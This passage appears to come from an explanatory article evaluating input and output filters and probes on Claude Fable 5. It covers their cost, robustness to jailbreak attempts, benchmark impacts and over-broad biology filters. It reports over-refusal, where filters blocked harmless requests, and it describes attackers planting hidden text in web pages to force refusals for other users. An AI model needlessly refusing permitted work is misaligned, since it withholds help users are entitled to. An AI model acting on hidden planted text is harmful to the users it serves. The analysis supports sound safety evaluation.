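The newest system adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, compared with about 24 per cent for the older filters, as reported in the 2025 paper.

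The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The last figure in the vulnerability column comes from a single success in about 198,000 attempts. At the older filters' rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025. But their own version of the older filters refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design.

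Theorem 1 of Ball and colleagues does not cover these filters. They take much less compute to run than the model, as the theorem requires, but the theorem concerns filters that receive only the prompt, not the model's internal values. The probe uses those values, so it benefits from computation the model has already done, and the second filter also processes the answer as the model generates it.

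Google's developers have studied probes for similar reasons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) estimates that using an equally capable language model to monitor every exchange could double the cost. Probes are far cheaper, but the paper found that those trained on short inputs did not work reliably on long ones. Cunningham and colleagues limited the text to 20,000 tokens when they compared their probe with other filters, so their comparison does not show how the probe handles longer exchanges.

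A developer can also make refusals less disruptive. When the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The company said that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, sometimes with harmless requests. This is a share of sessions, while the 0.05 per cent above is a share of single queries, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If each query had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of refusal, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one refusal.

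Outside tests suggest that these interventions lower scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, and 22.0 per cent overall. These figures imply that about 15 per cent of tasks went to the weaker model, which lowered the overall pass rate by roughly 0.8 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the safeguards lowered accuracy far more, from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent.

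Anthropic later explained that it had begun with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad filter caused needless interventions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. In September 2026 Anthropic announced narrower filters, and Axios reported 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer false alarms for cybersecurity, but attributes part of the reduction to a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction does not show that the filter became more accurate.

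Forced refusals are usually a smaller problem for language models than for image classifiers, because the attacker is often the user and only blocks their own request. But an attacker can block other people's requests by hiding text in a web page or document that their model will read. A user trying to get past a filter also learns something from each refusal about what the filter blocks. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic therefore charges for some requests that its filters block before the model has written anything. Users also pay this charge when a filter blocks a harmless question by mistake, so the company applies it only in the categories where it says such mistakes are rarest.
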